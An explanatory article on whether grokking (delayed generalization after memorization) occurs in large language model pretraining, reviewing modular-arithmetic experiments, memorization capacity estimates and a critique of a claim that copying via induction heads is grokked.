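# Does grokking occur when large language models are pretrained?

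## What grokking is and how language models are pretrained

Grokking occurs when a neural network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers in many small steps to bring the network's answers to a set of training examples closer to the correct ones. The network generalizes when it also correctly answers examples of the same task that it never trained on. Usually, performance on the training examples and the unseen ones improves together, or the network improves only on the training examples, which is called overfitting. In grokking, the network first overfits badly, then begins to answer the unseen examples correctly after much more training on the same training examples.

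Researchers first described grokking in 2022, in networks trained on a few thousand examples, each repeated thousands of times. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are trained on a vast body of text, most of it used about once. Whether grokking occurs under those conditions matters in practice. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that developers monitor training mainly through the average prediction error. If abilities can appear long after that error levels off, a flat error curve is a poor reason to stop training.

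### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most current language models, to complete tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around at the end like a clock, so 96 + 3 gives 2. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y in this arithmetic. There are 97 possible values of x and 96 of y (zero cannot be a divisor), so the full table has 9,312 equations. The researchers trained the network on a random half of these (the training set) and used the other half (the validation set) only to test it.

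Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol. The network had no digits and no information that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so it could learn what a symbol stood for only from the equations that contained it. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle.

The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the table that turns symbols into vectors. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training equations in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the validation equations stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to match its training accuracy. At the paper's usual batch size of 512 equations per step, nine steps make one pass through the training half of the equations, so a million steps are about 110,000 passes. The error on the validation equations grew between about step 100 and step 100,000 before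 it fell for good.

The network did not always generalize after fitting its training data. On a more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized the equations but never generalized in the steps it was given, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues saw long delays before generalization mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize at all. The size of the model also matters.

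### Measuring the delay

In a more recent experiment, Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, each from different random starting weights. The training data was 30% of the 9,409 possible sums, or about 2,800. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one pass through the data. All 30 networks had memorized their training sums within 250 steps. Of these, 29 later generalized, the earliest at step 6,500 and the latest at step 21,000. The other had not generalized when its run ended at step 25,000.

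The usual measure of grokking is a subtraction:

delay = t_test − t_train

Here t_train and t_test are the first steps at which training and test accuracy reach chosen thresholds, which Mehendale and Chopra set at 99% for training and 95% for test. The delay is 6,500 − 250 = 6,250 steps for their fastest network and 21,000 − 250 = 20,750 steps for their slowest. They recorded accuracy every 250 steps, so these delays are accurate to within about 250 steps.

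Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use the same subtraction but replace negative results with zero, so a delay of zero means no grokking. They set the test threshold at 98% and the training threshold at 99%. Some of their runs stayed between 98% and 99% on the test set for many passes, and a 99% test threshold would have made those runs look like grokking.

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a plain feed-forward network, which lacks the attention mechanism of a transformer. At step 8,000 its training accuracy averaged 97.8% and its test accuracy was below 5%. By step 10,000 training accuracy had passed 99% and test accuracy had reached 37%. Test accuracy passed 95% at about step 12,600. The delay was a few thousand steps, less than the network had needed to fit its training data. A delay this short would be easy to miss with widely spaced measurements, whereas the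 one in the original experiment was too long to overlook.

The network generalizes by replacing memorized answers with a rule. Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule for modular addition in 2023, and Mehendale and Chopra build on their analysis. The trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle and computes the cosine of the sum of two angles from products of their separate cosines and sines. This works for any pair of numbers, including pairs absent from the training set. The rule forms gradually while the memorized answers still dominate the output, and the network then loses the memorized answers. Test accuracy therefore starts to rise later than the rule starts to form, and it rises more abruptly.

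Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, it multiplied the weights by 0.999. It matters for grokking because a network that already fits its training examples gets almost no further correction from them, and weight decay can then move it from memorizing answers to using a rule that works with smaller weights. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this exactly for linear models, where only weight decay still moves the weights in directions that don't affect any training prediction. When Mehendale and Chopra reduced weight decay to a tenth or three tenths of its strength, their transformers memorized the training examples and did not generalize within 25,000 steps. Grokking does not strictly require weight decay, though. Power and colleagues ran their main experiment without it, and Mehendale and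 Chopra's feed-forward network generalized just as early without it.

### How a language model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token of a large text corpus, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At every position in a passage the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The training loss sums up how well this goes. For a passage of n tokens, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones,

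loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for the correct token, or about one in seven. A loss of zero would require the model to give a probability of 1 to every correct token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,304 tokens, the output size of some models in the openly published Pythia family, would have a loss of about 10.8.

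Because the loss is an average, very different predictions can produce the same value. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at half of all positions and 0.02 at the other half also has a loss of 2.0. It may have nearly memorized some passages and predict others very poorly, and no one can tell which from the loss alone.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, say that most large language models are pretrained for about one epoch, but there are exceptions. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on roughly 42 billion tokens, or about two passes through about 20.1 billion tokens of distinct text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a separate number of epochs for each source of text, so some documents can recur within a run while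 others appear once.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given training step. Researchers can test checkpoints to see what the model could do at different points in training, but the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 checkpoints of each Pythia model, of which 20 come from before step 10,000 and only 8 from between steps 47,000 and 143,000. Those 8 are nearly 14,000 steps apart on average, so a shorter delay in that period could go unnoticed.

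The tests are often benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-level mathematics word problems. A benchmark score reflects several abilities at once. Liu and colleagues observe that when a model stops improving on GSM8K, the cause may be its arithmetic, its planning over several steps or its understanding of the wording.

### How pretraining differs from the original setting

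Each sum in Mehendale and Chopra's training set came up at least 6,500 times before the network generalized, while a document in single-pass pretraining comes up about once. The training loss on a batch is computed before the model learns from that batch, so when the text is new, the loss already measures performance on unseen material. A low loss then shows that the model predicts text well, which it may do without memorization. Li and colleagues similarly observe that the loss on a document can settle at a low value before the model has trained on that document, and that earlier studies might have counted this as generalization. However, web text contains many copies and near-copies, so training for one epoch doesn't guarantee that the model sees each passage only once.

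The pretraining corpus is also more varied than a table of modular sums, which contains one task in one format. Web text includes news, program code, recipes and mathematics in unequal amounts, and much of it is noisy. A model may fit one part of this text early and another late while its average loss changes smoothly.

Pretraining also has no natural split between training and test examples of a single task, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, because the model trains on running text and researchers then test it on tasks of another form. Power and colleagues, by contrast, could split 9,312 equations at random and know exactly which ones the network had trained on. To look for grokking in pretraining, researchers have to build the split afterwards by searching the corpus for examples of the task, or redefine grokking,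 as Li and colleagues do for a model called OLMoE.

Finally, the loss in pretraining never comes near zero. In the standard demonstration of grokking that Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) plot, the training loss falls almost to zero within the first 1,000 of 10,000 epochs. A sum has one right answer, but a sentence that begins "She opened the" can continue in many ways, and no amount of learning removes that uncertainty. The formulas that researchers fit to language models' loss therefore include a constant term that remains however large the model and the corpus become. When a pretraining curve flattens at, say, 2 nats, the average loss has stopped improving, but the model has not necessarily fitted any particular example.

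### Three conditions for grokking

These differences make it easy to apply the word too loosely. A case counts as grokking here only if all of the following hold:

1. The model had fitted specific training examples of a task.
2. At that time it still did badly on unseen examples of the same task.
3. It later did well on the unseen examples, after a measurable delay.

Of Mehendale and Chopra's 30 transformers, 29 satisfy all three conditions. The other, which had not generalized by step 25,000, satisfies only the first two. They also trained networks on sums with shuffled answers, which fitted about 90% of their training examples but could not meet the third condition because there was no rule to find.

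The second condition is the one that discussions of language models most often overlook. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes a plateau in training error from delayed generalization because they concern different quantities. An account of grokking has to explain why test performance stays poor after training accuracy has become high, and a flat training curve doesn't show test performance. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that scores with a pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, and it recommends that grokking experiments also report continuous quantities such as the loss.

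Late skill learning is the phenomenon most often mistaken for grokking. In late skill learning, a skill appears late in training, but the model had not fitted examples of it earlier. Liu and colleagues tested language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks at about twenty checkpoints each, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. The models learned to copy first, then to perform simple operations on strings of letters, extract facts from a passage and match pronouns to names. They learned multi-step arithmetic late. The order was much the same across models, and tasks that combine two skills mostly appeared after the skills they combine.

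These models thus learn multistep arithmetic late, but a simpler explanation than grokking is that it depends on other skills they must learn first. Calling it grokking would require an earlier checkpoint at which the model could already solve arithmetic problems from its training text but failed on comparable problems that were not in it. Liu and colleagues did not divide their test questions this way because they were studying the order in which skills appear.

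## How data volume and model size decide whether a network groks

The main argument against grokking in single-pass pretraining is that the corpus holds far more information than the model's weights can store. The model should therefore never fit particular examples of a task before it learns the others, so there is no gap in performance between them for later training to close. Experiments on small networks largely support this argument and show how grokking depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. The argument is weaker for passages that recur in the corpus and for skills with few examples.

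### Training on unlimited data

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, compared training on scarce data with training on unlimited data. In one of their tasks, a two-layer transformer reads sequences of random tokens in which some stretches appear twice. A model can't predict a stretch the first time it appears, but it can predict the second appearance by looking back at the first. They trained one network on an endless supply of new sequences and another on a fixed set of 512 with strong regularization (methods such as weight decay that favor simpler solutions).

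The network trained on 512 sequences grokked. The network trained on unlimited data also learned the task abruptly, but its training and test performance stayed close because every training sequence was new to it. Nanda and Lieberum call the abrupt improvement a phase change, and they found one in several small tasks regardless of the amount of data. In their account, a phase change becomes grokking when there is so little data that regularization only slightly favors the general solution over memorized answers.

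A network that trains on endless new data never fits specific examples, so any abrupt improvement comes from learning a skill late. A sudden gain during pretraining is therefore weak evidence of grokking.

### The critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why the amount of data matters. They use the word circuit for a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into answers. A network can fit its training data with a circuit that stores the answers or with one that applies the rule. Either circuit produces logits, the raw scores that a network gives to the possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. Larger logits make the network more confident in correct answers and so lower the training loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training minimizes the sum

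total loss = training loss + α × ½ × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit that reaches the same logits with smaller weights is more efficient, and continued training strengthens it at the expense of the other.

A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every example added to the training set, so it becomes less efficient as the set grows. A circuit that applies the rule already handles the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, memorization is more efficient, and the network should not generalize however long it trains.

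"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured how weight size depends on dataset size in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. It trained some networks on random answers so that they could only memorize, and others on large datasets so that they would use only the rule. To produce the same logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the rule-using networks did not.

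The theory also predicted that grokking could reverse, which nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the whole table and continued to train them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from very high to almost zero, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened. They then trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended at a middling test accuracy, including one that reached 83% long after it had fitted its training sums.

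The critical size is only a lower limit on the data that grokking requires. A corpus with plenty of examples of a task is far above that limit, so the network should end up using the rule, but it may or may not memorize the examples first. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues with two hand-built circuits, the test loss fell late when the rule-based circuit learned more slowly than the memorizing one, and fell along with the training loss when both learned at the same speed.

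Varma and colleagues are cautious about applying their account of grokking to language models. It requires a memorizing solution that the network learns quickly, a general one that it learns slowly, and nothing in between. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits involved to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency, which makes a sharp transition less likely. Their account also depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it.

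### Memorization time and generalization time

Song and Ye measured the two speeds in real networks. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo p, for ten primes p from 97 to 139, using half of the equations as training data and ten random seeds per setting. Generalization time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Memorization time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network of the same size needs to reach 99% accuracy on an equal amount of random data, which it can only memorize.

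For a given prime, the smallest networks failed to learn either half of the table within the 5,000 epochs allowed. Somewhat larger networks generalized without delay because T_gen was shorter than T_mem. Even larger networks could memorize faster than they could generalize, so they grokked.

One might expect grokking to begin as soon as a model has the capacity to store its training set. The numbers for p = 113 show why it doesn't. Half of the table is 6,328 equations. Each answer is one of 115 tokens, the numbers 0 to 112 plus the division and equals signs, so the amount of information to store is

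K = ½ × 113 × 112 × log₂ 115 ≈ 43,300 bits

Song and Ye trained their networks on random data and found that capacity grows by about 0.785 bits per parameter. Storing the answers should therefore take about 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 parameters. But memorization is extremely slow when the data would fill much of a network's capacity. In a separate set of runs, they trained networks on 6,328 random examples, two runs for each size:

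| Parameters | Share of capacity needed | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| about 99,000 | 56% | more than 30,000 |
| about 114,000 | 49% | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| about 146,000 | 38% | 814 on average |
| about 1,540,000 | 4% | 17 on average |

Song and Ye's formula for generalization time gives about 270 epochs for the 99,000-parameter network on real division. This network has nearly twice the capacity it needs to store the answers, but it learns the rule long before it could finish memorizing them.

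They summarized their measurements in two formulas, where P is the number of parameters:

T_gen = A × p^a × P^(−b)

T_mem = B × e^(γf), with f = K / (0.785 × P)

Here f is the share of capacity that the data would fill. The fitted constants are A ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸, a ≈ −0.452, b ≈ 1.11, B ≈ 2.94 and γ ≈ 15.5. For p = 113, the two times are equal, at about 100 epochs, near 240,000 parameters.

The networks began to grok at somewhat smaller sizes than this. At about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs for p = 113 generalized after they had fitted their training data, though the shortest delay was only two epochs. Song and Ye count grokking as consistent when all ten runs show a delay. Across the ten primes, consistent grokking typically began at a model size 32% below the measured crossing of the two times. The crossing size and the onset size rose together almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.988),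 and the crossing predicted the onset better than capacity did.

The exact position of the crossing is less reliable than the trend. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout active, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. When they measured the same networks without dropout, memorization times were two to fourteen times shorter. They also note that T_gen and the delay come from the same accuracy curve, so they are bound to be related to some extent.

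#### The prime beyond which grokking becomes inconsistent

The formulas also predict that grokking disappears when there is too much data. Setting T_gen equal to T_mem and writing x for γf gives

x − b ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects everything that depends only on the prime. The left side is smallest at x = b, where it equals b(1 − ln b) ≈ 0.99. R(p) falls as p grows, mainly because a larger table has more to store, and it reaches 0.99 at p ≈ 167.9. For larger primes the equation has no solution. Memorization then takes longer than generalization in a model of any size, and no model should grok consistently.

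Song and Ye fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139, so larger primes test the prediction. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs, though some individual runs at 197 had delays of one to six epochs. The predicted boundary of 167.9 is not exact, since consistent grokking still occurred at five combinations of model size and prime above it, with primes 173, 181 and 191. Its uncertainty interval is wide, from about 149 to 193.

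Song and Ye then reduced the training data at p = 197 without changing the task or architecture. With half of the equations in the training set, no model size grokked consistently. Consistent grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the equations, 210,000 with 30%, and 110,000 with 25%. This is the most direct evidence that more data can remove grokking. However, the largest of these tables has fewer than 40,000 equations, and Song and Ye leave natural language to future work.

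### How much text a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with the method that Song and Ye later adapted. They generated sequences of 64 tokens and drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One such token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no rule can compress it. The probabilities that a trained model gives to the tokens determine how many bits it takes to write the sequences down with the model's help. The saving is the amount the model has memorized:

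memorized bits = 704 × number of sequences − bits needed with the model

One study trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on datasets of many sizes. The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the amount they memorized leveled off. This limit was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

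Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li that estimated about 2 bits, and the 0.785 figure comes from much smaller networks that Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay. A calculation that uses 3.6 bits therefore favors memorization.

#### What happens when capacity fills

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. The test loss rose as the dataset approached a model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest it may happen because a model that can no longer store sequences one by one has to use patterns that the sequences share.

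They describe this as the start of grokking, but each point on their curves is a separate model trained on a different amount of text. The result is a comparison between models and shows no delay within a single run, so it doesn't meet the third condition for grokking. It agrees better with the runs at p = 197, where networks with more training data generalized without memorizing first.

#### A model with 7 billion parameters

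At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With that much training data, the 7-billion-parameter model could store an average of 0.0017 bits per token.

A model with a loss of 2 nats needs, on average, another 2 / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 bits of information to predict each token with certainty. Storing this information for all 15 trillion tokens would take about 43 trillion bits, roughly 1,700 times the model's capacity. Even a corpus of one trillion tokens would require more than 100 times the model's capacity.

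In practice, a single pass through the data leaves a model well short of its capacity. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, or about 256 passes through their largest random dataset of 8 million sequences. In the case they examined closely, the model had by then stored only a little more than half as much as it stored from smaller datasets, and they expected it to store more with more epochs. A model with 7 billion parameters is 350 times the size of the largest one they used to measure capacity, so applying their figure to it is a large extrapolation. But the shortfall is so great that a moderate error in the capacity figure would not change the conclusion.

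They also tested whether a model's loss on a passage reveals that the model trained on it. A score of 0.5 on this test corresponds to guessing, and they fitted a formula that predicts the score from capacity and dataset size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they chose a dataset size for which the formula predicted 0.55 and measured 0.546. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which in their account includes all contemporary language models, the formula gives 0.5. If an average training passage is no easier for a model than an unseen one, the model has not fitted that passage. The first condition for grokking then fails for typical text, so the later two do not apply.

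### Repeated passages and rare skills

The calculation concerns the average passage, but licenses, disclaimers, famous quotations and automated messages recur on many web pages. Morris and colleagues found that 1–2% of the 64-token sequences in FineWeb, a web dataset, were duplicates even though its makers had already removed duplicates with current methods. The same 7-billion-parameter model could hold the missing information for about 9 billion tokens if it stored nothing else. That is only 0.06% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but the model could still store the text that recurs most often.

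In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) examined which passages models memorize, mainly using a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They gave the model 32 tokens from a training passage and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens. Memorization increased with the logarithm of the number of times a passage was repeated, and simple strings needed fewer repeats than complex ones. Repeated passages made up most of the memorized text.

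Tirumala and colleagues found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) that larger models also memorize faster. Song and Ye attribute this to the same data taking up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity.

Duan and colleagues also found complex passages that the model could reproduce closely, apparently after seeing them only once. They tracked these passages from step 10,000 to step 43,000. The model's recall of individual passages rose and fell, but on average it did not fade. Some passages that it couldn't reproduce at step 10,000 reappeared by step 19,000, although it had not seen them again. This resembles grokking, but the model was recalling its own training text.

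Some of these passages may also have appeared in the training data more than once. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated if at least 30 of its tokens matched another training sequence. Their printed examples of single-exposure passages include an automated reply from a chat channel and a website disclaimer. Both are formulaic, so the corpus may contain many near-copies that differ too much to count as repeats. Even so, the model did not memorize the vast majority of the sequences they tracked.

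These results partly counter the storage argument. A language model does fit some passages during a single pass over its training data, so the first condition can hold for a minority of the text.

The same reasoning applies to rare skills. Memorizing half of the division table for p = 113 takes 43,300 bits, less than two millionths of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model. A model that size has enough capacity to memorize a skill with only a few thousand distinct examples, but it needs repeated exposure to them. Even the network with 1.54 million parameters needed 17 passes to memorize its random examples, far more than single-pass pretraining provides. A rare skill could therefore meet the first condition only if its examples recur in many documents or if developers deliberately repeat the corpus.

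Skills also differ in how much data they need. Replying to a comment on the 2022 post, Nanda said he did not expect a single amount of data to make a model grok a whole realistic task, because the amount would vary heavily from circuit to circuit. A corpus could contain far more than the critical number of examples for common grammar but barely enough for an unusual kind of calculation. A long delay before generalization would then be much more likely for the calculation than for the grammar.

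None of these studies shows that such a delay occurs in pretraining. The second condition is untested because Duan and colleagues measured recall of passages, which provides no unseen examples for testing whether the model has learned a rule. Researchers can run this test by planting rare arithmetic tasks in pretraining text, since they know which problems the model has seen and which they held back.

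## Copying from context in a 162-million-parameter model

Copying is a much more common skill than an unusual kind of calculation, because ordinary text constantly repeats names and phrases. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) made an early claim of grokking in ordinary pretraining. They pretrained a small language model on general text and found that its ability to copy from earlier in a prompt improved suddenly, long after the training loss had leveled off.

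### The copying test

The model has the same design as Llama, a family of language models from Meta, but has only 12 layers and 162 million parameters. It can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time (its context size). Lv and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, and saved checkpoints at regular intervals.

Each test prompt consists of 50 sequences of random tokens, about 18 tokens long on average. The prompt then repeats the first 12 tokens of one sequence, and the model has to continue with that sequence's last 6 tokens. Because the tokens are random and the vocabulary has 32,000 of them, the model would almost never get the answer right without copying it. Lv and colleagues used 500 such samples, tested every fifth position in the list of sequences, and averaged the results over three training runs.

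The training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues interpret the flat loss as a sign that the model had fitted its training data, and the surge as generalization that came much later.

The scoring probably makes the surge look sharper than it was. An answer counts only if the model copies all six tokens of the suffix. If a model copies each token correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 5% of the suffixes. At 80% per token it completes 26%, and at 95% it completes 74%. Steady improvement on single tokens would therefore look like a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

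### Update steps and tokens

Lv and colleagues then trained two more models, one with half the batch size and one with double. All three models could copy after about 38,000 update steps, although they had seen very different amounts of text. The researchers concluded that when copying begins depends on the number of updates, not tokens. Copying began earlier with a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger.

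The stated batch size is 64 sequences on each of 8 processors, and each sequence has 1,024 tokens. That gives

tokens per step = 64 × 8 × 1,024 = 524,288

At this rate, 15 billion tokens take about 28,600 steps, while 38,000 steps take 19.9 billion tokens, about a third more. The 15-billion-token and 38,000-step figures therefore can't both mark the onset of copying.

The figure of 38,000 steps may be the last point at which Lv and colleagues could compare all three models, rather than the point at which the standard model began to copy. The model with the doubled batch size used about 1.05 million tokens per step, so 40 billion tokens would have lasted it 38,147 steps. The standard model reached 20 billion tokens at the same step. If this reading is right, the standard model had already learned to copy by then, with an onset near step 28,600. The comparison would then show that the models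 had similar accuracy at equal steps, but not when each one began to copy.

### Induction heads

Language models copy mainly by means of induction heads. An attention head is a component that, at each position in the text, gives weights to the current and earlier positions and brings in information from those with large weights. In Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the opening of a Harry Potter novel provides an example. The name "Dursley" occurs several times in it, and the model's tokens split "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". Two attention heads in different layers work together to complete the name:

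1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. When "urs" appears again, a head in a later layer gives a large weight to the position that carries this information, which is the position of "leys". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

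The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random tokens the model has never seen together. It can also cause errors. After seeing "Mrs Dursley" twice, the model predicted "Dursley" again when the text had "Mrs Potter", and its loss on "Potter" went up.

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers over the course of training. Induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which they estimate is 1–2% of the way through training for large models. The training loss showed a small bump at the same time. Models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measure it with a score:

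in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is negative because later tokens are easier to predict. The gap between the two losses rose from below 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed there.

One-layer models never formed induction heads, since the procedure needs two heads in sequence. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. In-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. The architecture experiment gives better evidence that the heads' formation produces the ability, because it changes when they can form.

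In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the abruptness that does not involve memorization, though they regard it as speculative. In a task with random tokens, either head is useless without the other, so training at first does little to develop either. As one head improves, the other becomes more useful, and both improve faster and faster. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, provides evidence for this explanation. Removing one part of a circuit from Pythia models left a median of only 17% of the ability that depended on it.

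### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads start to form. Their formula is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates, B the number of sequences per batch and C the context size. They fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Their own models trained on one billion tokens in a single pass.

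With Lv and colleagues' settings, B = 512 and C = 1,024, the formula predicts that the heads begin to form after about 780 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also trained three small models with these settings. The heads in those models began to form after about 810 updates on average, if the reported values are base-10 logarithms, as the other values in the same table suggest. Exact recall of the repeated token always improved a little later, and the separate formula they fitted for when it begins gives about 1,200 updates here.

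These predictions are probably too early for Lv and colleagues' model. The formulas leave out the learning rate, which Lv and colleagues raised gradually over the first 2,000 steps. Their paper gives the full rate as 0.1, which is 200 times the rate Aoyama and colleagues used and may be a misprint. But even if the predictions are several times too early, the first induction heads would have formed well before step 28,600.

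Larger models also acquire simple copying early. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that induction circuits formed within roughly the first 2% of training in three models with about a billion active parameters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that two OLMo-2 models could copy a label that recurred in the prompt by step 10,000, the earliest checkpoint tested.

The surge at 15 billion tokens therefore probably came well after the model's first induction heads. One reason may be that the copying test is harder than the tests for induction heads. A prompt with 50 sequences is about 900 tokens long and full of irrelevant material, whereas Aoyama and colleagues measured recall on a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice. A model can have induction heads and still fail to copy over long distances. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), a standard model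 with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 active induction heads when tested on sequences of 128 tokens. On random sequences of 2,048 tokens whose second half repeats the first, its loss was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token the same probability.

The induction heads also change after they first form. Xu compared the heads present when the circuit formed with those in the finished models and found that only about a third of each group was also in the other. Some strong early heads faded, and other heads appeared late. The early circuit in Lv and colleagues' model may therefore have become stronger and more reliable over billions of tokens before it could pass their test.

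### Did the model first fit examples of copying?

Copying that emerges late in training counts as grokking only if the model had already fitted specific examples of copying. The training text contained no random sequences like those in the test, so Lv and colleagues could not measure training accuracy on the task. They relied instead on the fact that the training loss had flattened. But in single-pass pretraining, that loss measures how well the model predicts new text.

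The storage argument also applies to this model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 580 million bits. If its loss was around 2 nats per token when the curve flattened, memorizing the 5 billion tokens it had seen by then would have taken about 14 billion bits, about 25 times its capacity. It may have memorized some frequently repeated passages, but Lv and colleagues did not test this.

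Ordinary text contains examples of copying wherever a phrase recurs within a document. A model without induction heads predicts these repeats poorly in both its training text and new text. Once it has induction heads, it predicts them better in both, so it never goes through a stage of doing well only on the examples it trained on. Nanda and Lieberum's network that trained on endless new sequences also had no such stage. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with five-digit addition, a model that received new sums at every step did not grok, but one limited to 700 sums did.

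Lv and colleagues also argue that copying has other features of grokking, but these features are not specific to it:

- **Dependence on update steps.** They compare their result with the finding by Wang and colleagues in 2024 that the amount of data does not affect the speed of grokking. However, they changed the batch size, and each model still trained on new text throughout. Aoyama and colleagues' models also started forming induction heads after nearly the same number of updates when the batch was large. Going from 128 to 512 sequences per batch reduced the number by only about 16%, and these models made a single pass through their data. Nor is the speed of grokking always independent of the amount of data. In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 30% of the table grokked more slowly than those trained on 50%, and that those trained on 60% or more generalized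 at once.
- **Order of formation.** In the one model that Lv and colleagues examined, induction heads formed in shallow layers first and in deeper layers later. They relate this to the finding that grokking builds circuits in deeper layers. But an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and shallow layers can supply that head sooner.
- **Regularization.** Dropout of 10% on the attention weights moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion, although accuracy then fluctuated more. Both dropout and weight decay raised the final accuracy. Regularization can help a network learn a general skill whether or not it has memorized anything first, and Nanda and colleagues observed that dropout seemed to slow grokking in modular addition.

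### The in-context learning score

The paper's reviewers raised a related objection, which Lv and colleagues answer in the published version. They concede that the training loss does not show when copying has saturated, because the model is trained to predict natural text while the test measures copying. They therefore measured Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which settled at −0.5 nats after about 4,000 steps. They take this as evidence that copying on the training data had saturated by then, long before test accuracy stopped improving.

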